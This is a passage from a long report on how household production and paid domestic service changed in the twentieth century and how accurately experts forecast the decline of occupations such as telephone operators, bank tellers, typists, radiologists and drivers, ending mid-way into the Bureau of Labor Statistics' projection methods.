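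Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked the old studies to modern surveys to estimate how much time the whole population spent on home production, which is roughly what this report calls household production. The weekly hours of prime-age women fell by about six between 1900 and 1965, or less than an hour a decade, and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005, or three hours a decade. Vanek's data ended in the 1960s, when the faster decline was only beginning. The weekly hours of prime-age men rose by 13 over the century.

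Men's hours rose by slightly less than women's fell, yet Ramey found that time spent per head of the whole population increased slightly. This is partly because children do little housework and there are now fewer of them. For example, a family of five in which the two parents do 50 hours of housework averages 10 hours a head, while a family of three in which they do 45 hours averages 15. Older people also do more than average. In 2025 Americans over 65 spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 43 minutes for those aged 15 to 19.

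### Why the hours fell so slowly

The average household shrank from more than four and a half people in 1900 to about two and a half today. Cooking for two takes nearly as long as cooking for four, so the same number of people need more hours of cooking and cleaning when they are spread across more households.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Once clothes were easy to wash, people changed them more often. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in 2000 that the discovery of germs persuaded housewives between the 1880s and the 1930s that their family's health depended on a clean house. Standards may have fallen again more recently. Turbin (1995), in *Domestic Service Revisited*, mentions estate agents' complaint that even expensive American homes were going on sale in an embarrassing state, and says other observers had noticed a wider decline. This evidence is thin, but such a decline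 would help to explain why women's housework hours fell faster after 1965, when most important appliances were already common.

The loss of servants explains only a small part of the time housewives spent on housework. By Stigler's figures, the United States had one servant for every 11 or 12 women who kept house without pay in 1900, and one for every 16 in 1940. Assuming servants worked 60 hours a week in 1900 and 50 in 1940, their weekly work per housewife fell from about five hours to three. That loss of two hours is small beside Kneeland's 51 hours, but it was much larger in the middle-class homes that had kept a maid, and middle-class women wrote most of the early diaries.

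### Housework today, in hours and dollars

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives daily averages for 2025, which come to these totals over a week:

| Activity | Men (hours a week) | Women (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, laundry and similar work | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Preparing food and clearing up | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Lawn and garden | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Household management | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| All household activities, including repairs and pets | 11.1 | 16.7 |
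| Buying goods and services | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Caring for household members | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The last three rows add up to about 26 hours for women and 18 for men. Among adults living with children under 18, those without a job spent 3.1 hours a day on household activities and those with a job spent 1.7. While time spent on cleaning has fallen, Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey reported in *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) that American parents, especially those with college degrees, had spent far more time on child care since the mid-1990s.

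The US government also estimates what this work is worth. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, treats the household as a firm that sells its services to itself and makes no profit. The value it adds is then

value added = R × K + W × L,

where L is the hours of housework, W the wage, K the stock of equipment such as stoves and cars, and R the yearly cost of using it. To compare a home-cooked meal with a restaurant meal, Bridgman also adds the cost of the ingredients. If an hour of cooking is worth $18, the use of the stove $1 and the food $12, the household has added $19 of value and consumed a meal worth $31.

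On this basis, American households added about $5.6 trillion in 2024, or 16 per cent of GDP when their work is included. Their services made up 30 per cent of all consumption. The total depends heavily on the wage used to value the work. The official method uses the pay of domestic workers, so low pay for cleaners reduces the estimated value of everyone's housework.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, BEA (2022), found that household production's share of extended GDP had fallen since 1965, even after the lockdowns of 2020 raised it. Most of the fall came before 2003. Since then the share has slipped from 18 to 16 per cent, and Bridgman attributes much of this to the growth of health care and other services that households seldom produced. Americans did not hand most of their housework over to companies. In a category that combines food services and hotels, households still produced 67 per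 cent of consumption in 2024, down from 71 per cent in 2003. These figures leave out some of the work that has moved out of the kitchen, because a family that heats a frozen dinner still counts as cooking at home.

Gilman was right that more cooking and cleaning would become paid work, but wrong that they would leave the home. More than 120 years later, 81 per cent of Americans do some household activity on an average day. Only 2.2 per cent spend any time arranging or buying household services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, although this figure leaves out customers whose cleaners come while they are at work. Davis gave no date for her prediction, but private housework has not shrunk to a remnant in the 45 years since her essay. Women's hours have fallen in good part because women took jobs and men did more housework, and much less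 because of the teams of industrial cleaners she described.

### A million American servants

In 1870 more than half of working women in the United States were household workers, according to Turbin, and domestic service remained their most common occupation until 1940. In 1946 Stigler forecast that the number of servants would fall from about 2.2 million to perhaps a million within a generation, a forecast that can be checked against later counts.

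The census counted about 1.5 million private household workers in 1950, 1.8 million in 1960 and 1.2 million in 1970. *Never Obsolete* reports that their share of the female labour force had dropped to under 4 per cent by 1970. Stigler had raised his own figures by 15 per cent to allow for servants the census missed, and the same correction would bring the 1970 count to almost 1.4 million. The government's monthly household survey gave higher numbers than the census, with about 1.5 million in 1970, falling to about 1.2 million in 1975 and 1 million in 1980. In both series, the number came close to a million between 25 and 35 years after the forecast.

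The forecast was right, and it was more accurate than the obvious alternatives. Assuming no change would have given an error of about a million. So would agreeing with the chair of the National Committee on Household Employment, who said in the late 1940s that servants were "gone forever".

Household technology explains the fall less well than Stigler expected, because demand for servants seems to have stayed strong. *Never Obsolete* reports that the percentage of families who could afford a housekeeper more than doubled in the 1960s, while the number of live-in workers available fell by more than a quarter. In 1968 an immigration official claimed that 5.5 million homes wanted help and that willing Americans could meet only about a quarter of the demand. Employment agencies had an interest in such figures because they wanted visas for foreign maids, but the workers' actions also suggest a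 labour shortage. Black women left domestic service as other employers began to hire them, and some of those who remained organised for better pay and treatment.

Stigler had seen part of this mechanism. More than half of the servants in his data were Black women and immigrants, and he thought discrimination kept many of them out of other jobs. He also thought city life, rising incomes and more wives with jobs would increase demand for servants, but he judged that smaller families and better technology had outweighed these factors up to 1940.

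Later counts of domestic workers depend on whether they include people employed by agencies. In 2020 the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the number at about 2.2 million, almost exactly the 1940 figure, but more than half were home care aides who worked for agencies. Households directly employed fewer than a million cleaners, nannies and carers. The American workforce had more than tripled since 1940, so domestic work was a much smaller share of employment than before, even with agency workers included.

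### Coser's argument that the servant was obsolete

Lewis Coser argued in *Social Forces* in 1973 that modern people would no longer accept the role of the servant, meaning the expectations that master and servant had of each other.

Coser gave three reasons why domestic service would disappear. A servant's position depended more on "ascribed status", meaning her birth, sex or race, than on her abilities. Her employers judged her by "particularistic standards", such as loyalty to the family, instead of rules that applied to everyone in the trade. And her duties were "diffuse", meaning that nobody had written them down, so the family could ask for almost anything at any hour. An office or factory worker has a job description, fixed hours and a private life that the employer has no claim on. Once such jobs are available, Coser argued, only people whom society already treats as inferior will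 become servants, and their presence lowers the standing of the work further, which drives away anyone else who might have taken it.

Sarti shows that Coser's belief that domestic service was finished was already common around 1900, when employers complained that they could not find good maids. The belief had some basis in census figures, since servants had been falling as a share of the workforce in several countries since about 1880. The decline stopped or reversed between the wars, partly because governments steered unemployed women into service, and resumed after 1945 as new public services took over some of the work. When Italian employers wrote angry letters to the magazine *Epoca* in 1958 about a law that gave maids new rights, its editor, Enzo Biagi, asked them to be patient because their maids were "the last of the Mohicans".

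In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that domestic service develops in stages: families do their own domestic work in poor economies, paid service expands as cities and a new middle class grow, and it shrinks again in fully industrial countries. Theresa McBride's history of servants in England and France (1976) reached a similar conclusion. Sociologists who expected this decline saw little reason to study domestic service in Europe and the United States, and few were studying it when the trend changed.

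### The return of paid domestic work

From the 1980s, researchers began to notice growth in paid domestic work. In 1984 the sociologist Saskia Sassen described a rising flow of women from poorer countries into domestic work in American cities, and in 1994 the geographers Nicky Gregson and Michelle Lowe reported a "resurgence" in Britain. By the time of Todd's article on twentieth-century Britain, one in ten British households employed a domestic worker. Italy had more than 800,000 registered domestic workers in 2024, about half of them carers, and many others work unregistered.

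*Never Obsolete* describes two studies that found growth in domestic employment in the United States. In 1998 Ruth Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth found an increase between 1980 and 1990 in cities with many immigrants, such as Los Angeles. The sociologist Mignon Duffy found that the number of domestic workers rose strongly between 2000 and 2008. They made up about 3 per cent of all employed women, close to the figure for registered nurses.

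The same article gives the ILO's world estimate, published in 2021, of 75.6 million domestic workers, three quarters of them women. They make up 2.3 per cent of all employment. Domestic work provides a third of women's employment in the Arab states and 11 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. An earlier ILO report, from 2013, estimated 33.2 million domestic workers in 1995 and 52.6 million in 2010. Comparing the two reports overstates the growth since 2010, because the newer estimate uses better data.

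Most explanations start with women's employment. By 1976 nearly half of American mothers with children under 18 were in the labour force, and many more joined over the next 25 years. Men took on some extra housework but did not make up the difference, so families who could afford it hired another woman. As the population aged, demand also grew for people to look after frail parents.

Inequality affects who can afford domestic help. If an hour of cleaning costs $20, a lawyer who keeps $60 of each hour's pay can buy it with 20 minutes' work, while a nurse who keeps $25 needs 48 minutes. The wider the gap between the customer's pay and the cleaner's, the more sense it makes to hire. Milkman and her colleagues found that income inequality explained differences in domestic service between American cities better than any other factor they tested. Duffy reached a similar result, as did a comparison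 of 74 countries. Domestic service was also at its low point in the decades after 1945, when incomes were more equal. But such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of inequality from that of migration, because unequal cities also attract many immigrants.

Immigrants filled domestic service jobs. After the United States changed its immigration law in 1965, live-in household workers were the largest group among those approved for job openings in the first seven months. Others came without papers, and officials in 1968 guessed that at least 20,000 "illegal maids" were around New York alone.

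Government policy affects how much households rely on domestic workers. After 1945, public nurseries and home helps took over work that servants had done. In Italy, where such services remained limited, Sarti links the growth of migrant care work to rapid ageing, women's rising employment and men's small share of the housework. Some governments have directly encouraged hiring. Sweden, for example, has refunded half the labour cost of household services through the tax system since 2007.

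### Does an hourly cleaner count against Coser?

On a strict reading, cleaners and carers do not contradict Coser's prediction, because he expected work like theirs to replace the live-in servant's. A cleaner who visits six homes a week for three hours each, sets her own price and goes home afterwards is close to what he described. So is a carer whose agency gives her a rota and a list of duties. Live-in servants are rare in the United States, and already were in 1955, when by one estimate only about 200,000 families had one.

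The case against Coser begins with how hourly workers are treated. Ethel Parker, an American household worker, complained in 1973 that her employers called her "Queen Esther", expected her to call them "Mr. and Mrs." and made her use the back door. She was paid to do a job and went home at the end of the day, yet they still judged her by her status. *Never Obsolete* adds that Coser generalised from the British butler and overlooked the washerwoman and the colonial nanny, whose work had never fitted his model as well.

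Live-in work has also come back, which is harder for him to explain. Sarti observes that the growth of domestic work in several places has included workers who live with their employers, an arrangement that scholars had regarded as out of place in a modern society. A migrant who sleeps in the room next to an old man with dementia has little time to herself. *Britain's Secret Slaves*, a 1993 book by the sociologist Bridget Anderson, describes overseas domestic workers in Britain.

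Coser's reasoning can explain who does this work. He wrote that only people with "peculiar stigmas" would still enter service, and women without immigration papers or other options are in much the same position. He wrongly assumed that a rich country would run out of such people. Migration kept up the supply, and rising inequality let more households afford to hire help.

The ILO's figure of 75.6 million can't be used to judge Coser's forecast, because it combines live-in servants with cleaners who come for two hours a week. For live-in servants, the verdict on his forecast is "right in some places", since it holds for most of the United States and northern Europe but fails in Italy and the Gulf states, where families commonly house the women who work for them. Many people used his article as a forecast about paid housework in general, and in that sense it was wrong within about a decade.

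## Histories of single occupations that were expected to vanish

Bessen found that automation ended only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. People often cite this as evidence that machines hardly ever end an occupation, but the finding is narrower than that.

### What the count leaves out

Bessen counted an occupation as automated away only if machines had taken over the work itself. Including those that Fox News reported as lost to obsolescence or falling demand, 38 of the 270 occupations (14 per cent) had disappeared by 2010. A forecaster who predicted in 1950 that telegraph operators would disappear would have been right, whether or not their loss counts as automation.

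Bessen's count also treats an occupation as a survivor even if it has lost nearly all its workers, so the declines that Sampson describes in *Predicting Job Automation* would not change the total. Sampson cites government figures showing that from 2001 to 2017 the number of American telephone operators fell by 90 per cent, telemarketers by 61 per cent, medical transcriptionists by 47 per cent and travel agents by 45 per cent.

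Work can also pass from one occupation to another without either disappearing. Before the 1980s, a designer sketched a page and sent it to typesetters, who pasted it up and redid it after each round of corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers set the page themselves, so the number of designers grew while the number of typesetters fell.

The headcount of each occupation therefore tests a disappearance forecast better than a list of surviving titles.

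### Telephone operators

To make a call through an early telephone exchange, a caller lifted the receiver and asked an operator for a connection, and the operator plugged a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented a mechanical replacement around 1889, and the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. With automatic exchanges, callers dialled the number themselves, and each turn of the dial moved a switch.

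By 1910 only about 300,000 of 11 million American telephone subscribers had automatic service, which connected calls without an operator, according to Price (2019) in *Goodbye, Operator*. Most of those 300,000 were customers of small independent companies. The Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, thought operators gave better service because they took messages, gave the time and called the police. It installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32 per cent of Bell telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the last Bell exchange changed over in 1978.

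Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay in replacing telephone operators to how much else depended on the switchboard. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting and billing around operators, so replacing them meant changing the rest of the business too. A single exchange needed two or three years of preparation, including new telephones, numbers and directories.

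The machine also saved much more in large cities than in small towns, because manual switching became harder to run as the number of possible connections grew. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Price thinks rising wages after the First World War were the main reason AT&T changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the complexity of large networks, because population was by far the best predictor they tested of which cities changed over. Both explanations could be right if wages affected when AT&T began and city size affected where.

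In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected dial equipment to cut the number of telephone operators in large cities by up to 70 or 80 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared smaller cities before and after they adopted dial and found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, almost at once. Their estimates for larger cities were similar, so the engineers were about right.

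In 1940 a speaker at a Congressional hearing warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. The prediction was right about the direction of change but almost four decades too early. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline in operators' jobs might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future could handle credit card calls, conference calls and enquiries. Bell installed its first permanent electronic exchange the next year. By 2019 American telecommunications companies employed 1,460 operators.

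For a generation, the national number of operators did not show the effect of dial equipment. Price gives about 178,000 operators in 1920, 342,000 around 1950 and fewer than 250,000 in 1960. Americans were making so many more calls that long-distance service and the exchanges not yet converted to dial needed more additional operators than the converted exchanges cut. The 1917 forecast was correct about the cities it covered, but it would have looked wrong to anyone who judged it by the national total in 1950.

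Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 changed to dial telephones before the 1940 census. The change removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group the companies mostly hired. Yet later groups of young women in those cities were no less likely to have a job. Among those who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 and in restaurant work by 0.8. Employment did fall in the cities that suffered most in the Great Depression.

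The economy adjusted to dial telephones mainly through people who had not yet started work, and women already working as operators did worse. Census records seldom allow historians to follow women, who usually changed their surnames on marriage, so economists traced the operators through family trees compiled by genealogists. Ten years later, operators from cities that had changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those from other cities. Those who had been over 25 at the time of the change were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still employed, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change.

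### Textile workers and bank tellers

During the nineteenth century, mechanisation removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. If sales had not grown, the same share of weaving jobs would have gone. According to Bessen, the number of weaving jobs instead rose for decades, because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities. Those jobs were at power looms in factories, while the hand weavers' trade collapsed.

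Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* uses two centuries of data to show that jobs in the American textile, steel and car industries grew while price cuts brought in many new buyers, then fell as demand became sated. A forecast in 1850 that cotton mill jobs would decline would have looked wrong for decades. American cotton mills have since lost more than nine tenths of their mid-twentieth-century workforce, although imports caused part of the later fall.

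Many people expected the cash machine, or ATM, to eliminate bank tellers' jobs because it took over the task most associated with them. Econlife, a blog that summarises Bessen's research, reports that the number of American ATMs rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Bessen argues that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In his book *Learning by Doing* (2015), he estimated that tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Together these changes imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches, so the extra branches replaced most of the lost jobs. Some of the new branches probably resulted more from deregulation than from ATMs, since Congress removed most limits on banking across state lines in 1994.

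The number of tellers has since fallen steeply. These counts come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also forecast the numbers:

| Year | Tellers | What the bureau forecast from there |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | 689,000 in 2016 |
| 2014 | 520,000 | 480,000 in 2024 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 in 2035 |

The 2006 handbook entry *Tellers* wrongly predicted that employment would grow as new branches in supermarkets and longer opening hours created jobs, although it added that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". The 2014 forecast, which PaymentsJournal reported under a headline saying that tellers would not soon become extinct, was for a fall of 8 per cent. The actual fall by 2025 was 35 per cent.

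An economist at the investment firm Vanguard, writing in Fortune (2026), attributes the fall in bank teller jobs largely to mobile banking. ATMs had automated a task inside the branch, but phone apps removed the need to go there. Branches were the main way of banking for 36 per cent of customers in 2007 and 9 per cent in 2025. The journalist David Oks makes the same argument in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). Researchers at the Richmond Fed, a regional part of the US central bank, used mobile phone location data to show that visits to branches dropped sharply between 2019 and 2021, after which branches closed faster.

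Smartphones cannot have started the decline, because the number of tellers had already fallen to about 560,000 by 2010, when few customers banked by phone. The financial crisis is a more likely cause. In its latest forecast, *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects fewer tellers in each remaining branch, as video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several sites.

Bessen's account of the ATM was accurate for the years he described. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time* shows that the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007. But by 2016, when he suggested that the ATM might be a typical case, the number of tellers had been falling for years.

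### Typists and secretaries

Typing was one of the jobs that absorbed young women who would once have become telephone operators, and there were forecasts that it would disappear too. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, recall that people expected the computers of the 1960s to destroy clerical jobs. Instead, the clerical share of American employment rose from just under one worker in ten in 1940 to one in five in 1980. The number of clerical workers grew even through the recession of 1975.

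In June 1975 *Business Week* published "The Office of the Future", which became the best-known prediction of how offices would change. George Pake, who ran the Palo Alto research centre of the photocopier company Xerox, expected that within 20 years he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents and receive mail. He was almost exactly right. The consultant Vincent Giuliano expected the use of paper for records and letters to be falling by 1980. Office paper use instead kept rising until around 2000, partly because computers and laser printers made printing so easy.

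These forecasts were about equipment. To turn them into forecasts about jobs, other people had to decide which jobs consisted mostly of typing. A typist who produced a 20-page report and retyped it after each of three rounds of changes typed 80 pages. On a word processor, she typed 20 pages and perhaps two more for each round, or about 26 in all. Because revising was easier, people revised more, which protected some typing jobs for a while. Then personal computers let people type their own reports.

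The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted nearly a million typists and word-processor operators in 1988 but only about 40,000 in the early 2020s, although typing itself has never been more common. The bureau counted about 3.4 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 1988 and 3.5 million in the early 2020s, but their share of employment fell by more than a quarter because the workforce grew. Executives' and lawyers' secretaries became much scarcer, while doctors' offices hired more people to book appointments and deal with insurers.

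A forecast based on the "office of the future" would have been right about typists, but right about secretaries only in terms of their share of employment. In 1986 it was too early to judge such a forecast. Hunt and Hunt noted that clerical employment fell from 1981 to 1982, the first clear fall in a quarter of a century, just as word processors were arriving. But the fall also coincided with the deepest recession since the 1930s, so they could not attribute it to either cause.

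### Radiologists

Radiologists' work was expected to be easier to automate, because reading an image looks like a single task. In 2016, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and allowed ten years for software to outperform them. That period ended in late 2026.

The part of his forecast about reading images has held up well. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, whose cancer results appeared in 2025, radiologists who used AI to sort screening mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Software had matched specialists on many narrower tests years earlier.

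Hinton's implied forecast about radiologists' jobs has failed. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reported that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, roughly 48 per cent higher than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016 and was using more than 250 AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

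One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest advising other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. If software halved the reading time, it would free 18 per cent of each radiologist's hours, and the same staff could handle about 22 per cent more work. If scanning grew by 4 per cent a year, it would use up that extra capacity in five years.

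A 2025 estimate by the radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues put the number of CT scans in the United States at 93 million in 2023, up 30 per cent since 2007. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reported that demand for CT and MRI scans grew by about 8 per cent in 2024, while the number of radiologists grew by under 5 per cent. An ageing population would have needed more scans anyway, but faster reading can also raise demand, because doctors are more willing to order a scan if they will get the result that afternoon. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists became quicker and Americans had more scans. Demand for cloth rose in the same way when weavers became faster, which kept them in work.

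Regulation slows the replacement of radiologists by AI because the US Food and Drug Administration authorises each product for a stated use, such as flagging a possible bleed in a head scan. By 2025 it had authorised more than 700 AI products for radiology, nearly all of them to assist a doctor. A hospital that wanted to do without radiologists would need products for every body part and disease, plus a rule for choosing among them. A maker that wants its software to report on scans alone must also show that the software is safe when nobody checks its reports.

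Liability also helps keep radiologists employed. When a radiologist signs a report, the hospital and the patient know who is responsible for an error, and the doctor's insurer covers it. Mousa found that some American malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes without a doctor's review. Even with better software, this obstacle will remain unless insurers or lawmakers change the rules.

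If the United States had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking on radiology trainees in 2017, it would have had no newly trained radiologists from 2022, because the training takes at least five years after medical school. Roughly 1,100 finish each year, so by the end of 2026 the country would have had about 5,500 fewer radiologists, out of a workforce of under 40,000.

### Drivers

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about driving, judging it too hard to automate. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to do. The driver takes in so much at once that Levy and Murnane could hardly imagine anyone writing rules to reproduce the task. Evidence at the time supported them: in a March 2004 contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the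 US military's research agency, the best entry covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course.

Five vehicles completed a similar course the following year. In 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with little human help. Sampson counts Levy and Murnane's judgement among those since proved wrong. The engineers had trained software on examples and combined it with detailed maps and laser sensors, rather than writing the rules that the economists found hard to imagine.

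Many forecasters then took the opposite view, that driving would soon be automated. In 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that driverless trucks could cut the need for drivers in Europe and the United States by 50 to 70 per cent by 2030. The estimate depended on rapid adoption, but popular articles often presented it as a plain prediction that truckers would soon be gone.

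Zimmer's forecast was wrong on its date, since human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides in 2021. But Waymo, Google's sister company, gave about 15 million paid rides without a driver in 2025 and was giving some 400,000 a week in early 2026. Baidu's driverless service in China had reached about 250,000 rides a week by late 2025. The American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

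The number of heavy-truck drivers has not fallen as predicted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million in 2014 and 2.2 million in 2024. Employment in the trucking industry fell slightly after 2022, but freight had slumped, and there were far too few driverless trucks to have caused the decline. Even a thousand such trucks, each running day and night and doing the work of three drivers, would replace little more than one in a thousand American heavy-truck drivers.

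Ride-hailing is a closer test of whether driverless cars will replace drivers. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides equal the work of about 5,000 drivers, concentrated in a few cities. The market research firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had caught up with Lyft in Waymo's San Francisco service area by 2025. Any loss of work should therefore show in drivers' earnings there well before it shows in national figures.

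Levy and Murnane's view of the technology proved wrong within a few years, but the employment forecast that readers drew from it held for at least two decades. The forecasters of the 2010s understood the technology better but predicted jobs less accurately, because they paid too little attention to the cost of mapping each area, the rules in each state and the other things truckers do, such as securing loads and backing up to crowded docks. The 2030 estimate can't be checked for some years yet.

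### The lag between a working machine and lost jobs

All these forecasters had to predict correctly when a machine could do the task, when employers would use it widely, and when employment would fall. These dates were often far apart.

| Occupation and machine | First working version | Wide use | Fall in national headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, dial exchange | 1892 | 1930s | After about 1950 |
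| Bank tellers, ATM | Late 1960s | 1990s | None until other causes arrived |
| Bank tellers, mobile banking | Late 2000s | 2010s | Already under way, then faster |
| Typists, word processor and personal computer | 1960s | 1980s | 1990s onwards |
| Radiologists, AI image reading | Mid-2010s | Partial by 2025 | None by 2025 |
| Truck drivers, driverless trucks | Mid-2000s for driverless vehicles | A few routes in 2025 | None by 2024 that driverless trucks could explain |

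How long a machine takes to spread depends on how much else has to change around it. AT&T had to rebuild its billing for dial telephones, hospitals have to settle who is liable for a machine's mistakes, and driverless truck companies need depots where a person can take over for city streets. Mobile banking spread much faster than dial telephones because customers had already bought the phones for other reasons, and each could switch without waiting for the neighbours. Neither a 50-year lag nor a five-year one can therefore be assumed for other machines.

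The second gap closes when demand stops growing as fast as output per worker. Employment can then fall quickly, as it did for typists, who went from a large occupation to a small one in about three decades. Employers also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. AT&T lost up to 40 per cent of its operators every year, so an exchange could shrink a long way without dismissing many women. The bureau expects the number of tellers to fall up to 2035, but it still expects about 26,800 openings a year because so many tellers move on. The first people to notice the change are usually applicants, who are not included in counts of workers who lost their jobs.

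These histories help explain how jobs disappear, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the cases were included for being well known. Operators became famous because a huge occupation collapsed, and radiologists because a celebrated scientist was wrong about them. Suppose machines had destroyed most of the jobs in 20 of 270 occupations and spared the rest. One writer could fill a book with true stories about those 20, and another could do the same with 20 of the survivors, but readers would need the full list to calculate the rate of about 7 per cent. Researchers can partly guard against this bias by choosing occupations before looking at the outcome, as the sociologist Michael Handel did with 27 that people considered at risk.

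The conclusion also depends on when a history ends. In 2007 bank tellers were an example of machines creating jobs, but by 2025 their number had fallen more than two fifths below its 2006 level. The outcomes for radiologists and truck drivers are still undecided.

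## Tests that score many occupational forecasts at once

Famous forecasts, like famous occupations, are not a representative sample. Many of the forecasts became famous because they were wrong. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) opens with three examples. Days before the crash of 1929, the economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau. Sergey Brin of Google predicted in 2012 that driverless cars would be widely available within five years. In 2010, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 per cent over the next decade, but the number then fell by almost half.

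A collection of failed forecasts doesn't show how often forecasts fail. If economists make 1,000 forecasts, a writer who collects the ten worst will have ten failures whether 900 came true or only 100. Successful forecasts, such as Stigler's about a million American servants, seldom get into such collections because their outcomes seem obvious afterwards and they make dull anecdotes.

As with occupations, the remedy is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out, and then to score them all.

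### Futurists from a ready-made list

The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked the predictions that were old enough to judge. By his count, 7 per cent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true, 3 per cent of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10 per cent of Patrick Dixon's. He didn't score several others. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague, and most of Jacque Fresco's were about a time that hasn't arrived yet.

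The scores depend heavily on who grades the forecasts. In an article, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave Kurzweil 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and gave him 7 per cent. Most of that gap must come from how generously each man read the predictions, which is why a forecast needs to specify a measure and a date.

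Nobody on the list did well, so Luu picked some better forecasters from memory for comparison, which he acknowledges could introduce bias. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had been right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but a forecaster could easily match it by predicting only things that nearly always happen. A hit rate therefore means little without a measure of how hard the predictions were. Forecasters usually measure this by comparing their results with those of a naive model, a simple rule such as "nothing changes".

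Few of the futurists' predictions were about jobs. There is a much better sample for occupations because one government office has been forecasting nearly all of them for decades.

### How the US government forecasts occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics began its occupational outlook service in 1940 and published the first *Occupational Outlook Handbook* in 1949, according to its *Employment Projections* history. One purpose was to help returning soldiers choose careers. Before 1960, the staff relied mainly on informed judgement to predict whether an occupation would grow and by how much (Rosenthal, *The quality of BLS projections*, 1999). The bureau published its first formal numerical projections in the 1960s.

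According to Atalay, the bureau now begins by projecting the population, the share of people who will work or look for work, and the size of the economy. It then estimates how much consumers and foreign buyers will want from each industry, and how much labour the industry will need to produce it. Finally, it uses a large table, the National Employment Matrix, to divide each industry's workers among occupations.

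Airlines are an example. In 2019 flight attendants made up 25.8 per cent of workers in scheduled air transport, and ticket agents 13.9 per cent. Suppose the industry employs 500,000 people and the bureau expects it to employ 550,000 in ten years. If flight attendants keep their share, their projected number rises from 129,000 to about 142,000. If the bureau expects online booking to cut the agents' share to 11 per cent, the projected number of agents falls from 69,500 to 60,500, even though the industry is growing. The bureau adds up each occupation's figures across all industries to get its total.

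Staff start from past trends in these shares and adjust for new factors they expect to matter. In the 1950s the handbook predicted more work for archaeologists, because builders of the new highways would keep digging up artefacts. In the 1970s it predicted less work for barbers, because men were wearing their hair longer.

The bureau doesn't try to predict recessions. It assumes steady growth and full employment in the final year, so its totals can be badly wrong. Government Executive's *The Government Is Horrible at Predictions (So Is Everybody Else)* (2013) pointed out that the bureau had projected some 20 million new jobs for 2002–12, while the economy created about six million. The bureau also missed the boom in natural gas and the collapse of publishing, but it was right that health care, leisure and hospitality would keep growing. The miss on publishing matters more for judging forecasts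 that occupations will disappear, because the shortfall in total jobs mostly reflects the bureau's inability to foresee the business cycle.

### The government's scores

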